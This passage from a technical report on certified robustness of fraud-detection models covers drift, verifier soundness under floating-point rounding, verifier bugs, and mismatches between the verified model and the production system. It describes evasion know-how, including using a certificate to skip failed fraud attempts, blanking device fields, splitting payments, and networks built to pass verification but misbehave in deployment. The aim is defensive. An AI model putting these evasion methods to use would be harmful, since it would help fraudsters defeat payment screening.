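The evidence from IEEE-CIS, the card dataset closest to this report's main case, is more reassuring. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) trained models on the earliest 60% of payments and tested them on four later periods. Between 54% and 70% of the features had shifted significantly, but a random forest trained to recognise fraud did not perform significantly worse in any period, and Ozechi found no sign of concept drift.

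With 59,054 payments in each period, even tiny shifts are statistically significant, so the number of shifted features is a poor measure of danger. An isolation forest, which looks for unusual payments without using fraud labels, did much worse on the same payments. Its PR-AUC fell by 46% between the first and last periods, while the fraud rate fell by only about 13%, too little to explain the loss on its own.

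These studies measured ordinary performance. Certified recall could fall faster, because a fraud that the model still flags, but by a smaller margin, counts fully towards ordinary recall but may no longer get a certificate. An operator can watch for this by certifying newly confirmed frauds every month, although confirmation takes time because customers have to notice the fraud and complain first.

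### False confidence and help for attackers

Given these limits, Cullen and colleagues argue that current certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security". They worry that a company with a "guaranteed" model will see no need for other protection, and they compare this with privacy guarantees, which can become advertising when companies do not explain them. Their argument depends on how people are likely to understand the word "guarantee". They give no example of a company that dropped other checks because it had certificates.

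Experiments in *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggest that certificates can also help attackers. While the attack searches for an altered input that the model gets wrong, it jumps past the certified radius, since no such input can lie inside. Once it finds one, it reduces the alteration by moving back towards the original input, using the altered input's own certificate to calculate how far it can move while the model's decision stays wrong.

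On CIFAR-10 images at a noise level of 0.5, this attack's median change was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for PGD, and it took 0.53 seconds per image, compared with 2.17. On ImageNet, its median change was about half of PGD's, 1.14 against 2.05, but it succeeded on only 63% of images, compared with 82% for PGD. The medians cover only successful attacks, so they may make the method that failed more often look better than it is.

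A fraudster has less reason to keep changes small than someone altering an image, but could benefit greatly from needing fewer attempts. If a payment service responded to the €620 payment with "blocked, certified for €260", the fraudster would know that €600, €550 and €400 would also be blocked and could start at €350, which passes. The certificate would have helped the fraudster avoid three failed attempts and perhaps the loss of three stolen cards.

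Cullen, Liu and colleagues therefore advise keeping certificates confidential and releasing only the model's decision. Hiding the radius alone is not enough, because anyone who knows the noise level and the share of noisy copies assigned to each class can recalculate it. An attacker who sees only decisions might still train an imitation of the model and certify that instead, though this takes more work. The operator of a fraud-detection model loses little by keeping certificates confidential, since customers have no use for them. The operator can also use the attack in its own tests, where smaller evasions give tighter upper bounds on r*.

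Cullen and colleagues consider two objections to their position. They accept the first, that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement, but expect the false sense of safety to outweigh the benefit. The second is that certificates are currently meant for specialists, who understand their limits. They answer that managers and customers will also hear about the guarantees and may overestimate them.

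Mangal and colleagues defended certificates two years earlier, mainly by arguing that they end the cycle of new defences and stronger attacks, because a certificate also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. They acknowledged that distance budgets leave out much of what real attackers do, but saw resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement. A more realistic notion of similarity would probably need a second model to judge it, and an attacker could fool both models at once.

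They also argue that certificates are useful mainly when developers train the model to be certifiable, because verifying a finished network is slow. In the 2021 results they cite, a verifier needed up to five minutes per input to settle 80% of cases on a small image network. This objection is weaker for fraud teams, since Hossain and colleagues' exact checks on tree ensembles took only seconds.

The alternative views section does not discuss the theorems by Mangal and colleagues. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that no attack within the budget can change a certified decision, but they differ on whether people will remember that this guarantee holds only within the budget.

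### Which objections concern the proof

No objection in this section shows that a sound verifier issued a false certificate. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (2021), which proposes a defence for models that several parties train together, calls its certification algorithm "unassailable" for this reason. Because each certificate takes time, a defender can check only a limited number of inputs, and the paper's adaptive attack exploits this limit rather than the proof. A fraud team that certifies only a sample of its test frauds should likewise choose the sample at random and keep the choice secret from anyone who might benefit from knowing it.

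A stronger proof, whether from a better verifier or a larger certified radius, does not help with a wrong decision, poisoned training data or a new kind of fraud. A larger radius makes excessive invariance worse. No change to the verifier would stop people from publishing certificates or trusting them too much.

Account takeover and splitting are different, because the operator's choice of what to prove left them out. The operator can add them to the perturbation set and run the verifier again, but the new proof will probably cover fewer frauds.

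The charge of security theatre is therefore strongest against live use, where a bank might treat a certificate as a reason to trust an incoming payment. It is much weaker against certified recall measured before launch, because the operator already knows which payments are frauds and an attacker who sees only the system's decisions learns nothing from the certificates.

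## When the verified model differs from the running system

A certificate applies only to the function that the verifier reads from the model file. The system that screens live payments may compute a different function, because it also rounds its arithmetic, fills in missing values, applies rules and changes over time. A fraudulent payment can then pass in production even though a correct proof rules this out for the model.

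### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store most numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Single precision, a common format for machine learning models, keeps 24 binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 16,777,216, but just above that it has to skip the odd ones. Consider the sum

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216.

In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 can give 0 or 1, depending on the order of operations. If the computer works from left to right, the exact sum in the first step is 16,777,217, which single precision rounds to 16,777,216, so the result is 0. If it subtracts first and adds the 1 last, the result is 1. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits and gives 1 in both orders, but order can change its results in the same way with larger numbers.

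A model computes each score as a long sum, and the order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of payments scored at once. Parallel hardware splits a sum into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. Verifiers usually model the sums in exact real arithmetic, where the order makes no difference.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier gives correct bounds for the model in exact arithmetic, while a practically sound one gives correct bounds for every output the deployed system could produce. Many verifiers round their own calculations cautiously, which helps only with theoretical soundness. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't achieve practical soundness either, because the deployed system still rounds.

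### Networks that misled verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding could make an image classifier's certificate false. They changed an image's brightness until MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programs, could only just certify it, then searched the perturbation set for an image so close to the decision boundary that rounding errors changed its predicted class. They did this for several implementations of the same network on ordinary and graphics processors. Each implementation needed its own images because each rounds differently. To mislead CROWN, another verifier, they had to alter the network as well as the input.

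Szász and colleagues built networks whose decisions change with the computing environment. They did this by adding a small component, whose output depends on rounding, to an ordinary digit classifier. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another, run on a graphics processor, scored 98.11% when it received images in batches of ten and 0.11% when it received them one at a time.

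They then tested eight verifiers on 100 images. A practically sound verifier would have certified none of them, because some environment could change the decision on each one.

| Verifiers | Change of precision | Change of order, easy | Change of order, harder | Change of order, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | detected | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | detected | detected | missed |

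Every verifier missed at least two of the four problems, and Szász and colleagues attribute the successes in the third test to luck. β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN are both parts of α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competitions described earlier. The hardest test is weaker evidence than the others, since none of the eight environments the researchers tried triggered the hidden behaviour. They argue that a verifier should detect it anyway, because nobody can list every environment in which a network might run.

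If an operator buys or downloads a fraud-detection model, the supplier could have built it to pass verification and then behave differently in production.

### Rounding in models that nobody built to deceive

The risk is much smaller when operators train their own models. Jia and Rinard had to tune their inputs until the margin was tiny, and neither paper estimates how often rounding changes a decision in an ordinary model.

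Some evidence suggests that tiny numerical differences can change a verification result. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the tools twice, first requiring an exact violation and then allowing a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, 19 of the tool NNV's 747 certificates and 18 of CORA's 926 were newly scored as wrong, but none of α,β-CROWN's 1,493 were. These were borderline cases rather than proven errors, because a tolerance can make a counterexample count even when the exact property holds.

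For a tree ensemble, the operator can calculate how much rounding matters. If n trees' outputs are added in single precision, in any order, the error in the total is at most about

(n − 1) × 0.00000006 × (sum of the outputs' absolute values).

With 200 trees whose outputs are all between -0.1 and 0.1, the limit on rounding error is about 0.00024. A certificate therefore holds for any order of addition if the lowest total it guarantees is more than 0.00024 above the alarm threshold. If the lowest totals of certified frauds were spread evenly between 0 and 2 above the threshold, about one in 8,000 would fail this check. A model built to exploit rounding in this sum would need very large outputs, which would raise the limit and make the check fail.

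Rounding can also make the verified model and the running system disagree on a comparison. Suppose a tree tests whether an amount is at least €350.01. Single precision rounds this threshold to about 350.01001. If the production software keeps amounts in double precision, it puts a payment of exactly €350.01 below the threshold, while a verifier that uses one precision for both numbers treats the payment as meeting it. The two boundaries then differ by one cent, which matters only if the perturbation set ends exactly there. Storing amounts and thresholds in whole cents avoids the problem for amounts up to about €167,000.

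Neural networks are harder to verify because rounding errors pass from layer to layer. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are practically sound if the deployed system never varies its order of operations, precision or rounding rules, and the verifier uses the same ones. They offer no practically sound verifier for systems that vary them. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers as whole multiples of a small unit and makes rounding errors easier to limit.

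### Wrong answers from verifiers

Some verifier errors are ordinary software bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The table shows wrong answers in the main track, with the 2025 figures at zero tolerance.

| Tool | 2025 (2,699 problems) | 2026 (3,373 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | did not enter | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 58 |
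| SuperSimple | did not enter | 14 |
| ACT | did not enter | 10 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, NNV | 0 | 0 |

These figures include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false certificates. Agate's developer reported a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. An invalid counterexample does little harm, because running the model on it once exposes the error. A false certificate is more dangerous because the verifier's output doesn't show that it is wrong.

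The competition can also miss false certificates. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a certificate unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. In 2026 ACT certified all 200 problems for the ViT image networks, while α,β-CROWN certified 123. Nobody has shown that any of ACT's certificates is false. But the benchmark's designers had removed most images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and Ladner and colleagues report that the designers warn the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

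Two benchmarks address this problem. SAT ReLU consists of 100 networks built from logic formulas, half of which have a solution, so each right answer is known. All 14 of SuperSimple's wrong answers were on this benchmark, so an operator who starts with SuperSimple should check its results with another tool. SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed, has 60 problems, some with planted counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on it, and α,β-CROWN gave one, its only error that year.

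An operator can test a tree verifier in the same way. The operator can generate hundreds of small ensembles, find the true answer for each by checking every combination of leaves, and compare it with the verifier's answer. The test should include totals very close to the threshold, because many tree verifiers use mixed-integer solvers, which also calculate in floating point.

### Proofs that a second program can check

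A verifier can also output a proof for a second, simpler program to check. For the $900 payment in the four-tree example, the proof could just split the account's age at 30 days and give the lowest possible total in each part, 0.6 and 0.5. The checker would confirm that the two parts cover every allowed age, that each tree's lowest output is correct, and that both totals are positive. These checks do not depend on how the verifier chose the split, so a correct checker would reject a false proof even if a bug in the search produced it.

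Such records can be very long when a verifier has split a problem into millions of parts. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, so its rankings are still based on comparing tools with one another.

Tobler and colleagues took another route and proved that the certifier's code was correct. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check that a program meets a mathematical specification. They based it on the globally robust networks of Leino and colleagues, which use a limit on the steepest slope of the scores, and found three flaws in the earlier software:

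- **Slopes that were too small.** For some networks with small weights, the software underestimated the limit. Tobler and colleagues rescaled the layers of an ordinary digit classifier without meaningfully changing its true limit. The software then reported 98.42% verified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1.58. Within that radius, they found successful alterations for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the software had certified.
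- **Ties.** If a network gave every class the same score, the software certified the decision for any budget, although a tie lies exactly on the decision boundary.
- **Rounding.** With extremely small weights, the calculated slope rounded to zero, and the software certified everything.

The earlier software also estimated the slope by approaching the true value from below, so it could stop too soon and give a limit that was too low. The Dafny program approaches the value from above and calculates in exact fractions.

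The stronger assurance barely reduced the share of decisions that could be certified. At a radius of 0.3 on digit images, the new program certified 95.74%, compared with 95.76% for the old one. Calculating the slopes took 17 minutes for that network and 19 hours for one that classifies small colour photographs. After that, each decision took about 8 milliseconds.

The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts and covers only simple ReLU networks, not tree ensembles. Its specification also describes the network in exact arithmetic, so rounding in the deployed network can still cause an error, even though the certifier's rounding no longer can.

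### Blanks, categories and scaling

Most verifiers work on records that other software has already converted to numbers. A fraudster acts before that conversion and may be able to produce numbers outside the perturbation set.

Leaving a field blank is an easy way to do this. Suppose a fraudster in the four-tree example blocks the script that identifies the device, and the software fills the "new device" column with 0. The model then treats the device as known, and the payment passes at $800, just as it did from the stolen phone. A certificate covers a blank only if the filled-in value is in the perturbation set. Otherwise, the operator should add "blank" as an option for every field that the customer's side supplies and rerun the verifier.

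XGBoost can handle missing values without filling them in, by learning which branch to send them down at each comparison. A missing value left unfilled is outside every numerical range, so even a certificate for all possible account ages does not cover a missing age.

Encoding can cause a similar gap. If a bank introduces a fifth card type after training, some software sets all four card-type columns to 0. If the verifier assumed that exactly one column equals 1, its certificates don't cover that row. They remain valid for the four original types, but the operator needs to run the verifier again for the fifth.

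Neural networks also depend on how their inputs are scaled. Suppose the average payment is $100 and the standard deviation is $250, so a $900 payment is scaled to 3.2. If a monthly job recalculates the standard deviation as $320, the same payment becomes 2.5, and the network treats it as it used to treat a $725 payment. Certificates from before the update no longer describe the system, even though the network itself has not changed. The operator can prevent this by storing the average and standard deviation with the model and changing them only when retraining the network.

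The operator can catch many of these mismatches by sending the same raw payments through the verified version and the production system and comparing the scores. The sample should include payments with blank fields or unknown categories, as well as the altered payments that the attack found, because ordinary payments rarely reach the code that handles these cases.

### One action that changes several features

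Fraudsters can add to an account's history but can't edit it. Suppose an account has made four payments in the past month, averaging $50, and the model uses the number of payments, their average and the ratio of the new payment to that average. A fraudster who wants to take $900 can first make one or two payments of up to $500 each.

| Payments made first | Number in the past month | Average | Ratio for a $900 payment |
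|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | $50 | 18 |
| 1 | 5 | $40–$140 | 6.4–22.5 |
| 2 | 6 | $33–$200 | 4.5–27 |

A certificate that held these features fixed because they are bank records is true of the model but does not cover this fraudster. Allowing each feature a small independent change doesn't cover the fraudster either, because two payments can cut the ratio from 18 to 4.5. The operator can run the verifier once for each row of the table, using that row's ranges as limits on the features. The ranges include some impossible combinations, such as a low average with a low ratio, which can produce false alarms but not false certificates.

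If the production system refreshes its counts once an hour, payments within the same hour all get the old count, so the perturbation set has to include the out-of-date values as well as the correct ones.

### Rules and analysts

Many systems combine a model with hand-written rules. A rule can invalidate a certificate that a fraudulent payment will stay flagged only if it lets some payments through. For example, at a threshold of 0.25, the three-tree model blocks the €620 payment made abroad however the fraudster changes the amount. But if the system passes every payment below €30 without scoring it, the fraudster can get through by lowering the amount to €29.

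The certificate still holds under a passing rule if no record in the perturbation set meets the rule's conditions. Otherwise, the operator can add the rule to the ensemble as another tree, with an output of −100 for amounts below €30 and 0 for all other amounts, and run the verifier on the result. Adding the blocking rules in the same way may produce more certificates.

Manual review changes what a certificate guarantees. Suppose the system blocks payments that score above 0.8 and sends those between 0.4 and 0.8 to an analyst. A certificate at the lower threshold proves that no allowed alteration will get the payment approved automatically, but the analyst may still approve it. If 610 fraudulent payments are certified at 0.4 and 400 of them are also certified at 0.8, the other 210 could end up in review. If analysts stop 70% of the frauds they see, the system would stop at least 547 of the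 610 on average. The 70% comes from past cases, and fraudsters could lower it by making payments look ordinary. If the system releases payments when the review queue is full, the certificates rule out automatic approval only for the 400.

### Changes after launch

Operators often change their systems, and not every change requires a full new test. The table shows the minimum an operator must redo to keep its range for robust recall valid.

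| Change | Certificates for flagged frauds | Known evasions | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower alarm threshold | remain valid | may stop working | rescore missed and evaded frauds |
| Higher alarm threshold | may fail | still work | compare saved lowest scores, or rerun the verifier |
| New blocking rule | remain valid | may stop working | rescore missed and evaded frauds |
| New passing rule | may fail | still work | rerun the verifier with the rule included |
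| New fill-in values or scaling | may fail | may stop working | rerun both methods on affected records |
| New hardware or software library | remain valid if the margin exceeds the rounding error | may stop working if borderline | compare scores and check margins |
| Retrained model | no longer apply | may stop working | rerun everything |

If the lowest scores from verification were saved, the operator can check a new threshold against them without running the verifier again. In the four-tree example, the lowest total is 0.5, which corresponds to a fraud probability of 0.62. The certificate still holds if the operator raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60, but not if the operator raises it to 0.65.

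Retraining a model replaces the function that the proof covered, even if the new model has the same accuracy. So does compressing a model to make it faster. A certificate can still hold if the operator keeps the old trees and adds new ones. If a single added tree never gives less than −0.2, the four-tree payment's total cannot fall below 0.3, and its certificate still holds without running the verifier again. Ten added trees with a minimum of −0.1 each could lower the total to −0.5, so the operator would have to rerun the verifier.

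The time needed to repeat the checks limits how often an operator can retrain and keep its certificates current. The four and a half hours estimated earlier for 4,000 frauds would fit a weekly or nightly schedule but not an hourly one. The operator can run the checks on the new model while the old one stays in service. It should also save a digital fingerprint of the model, the preprocessing code and the rules with each set of certificates, so that it can detect when a routine update has made the running system differ from the certified one.
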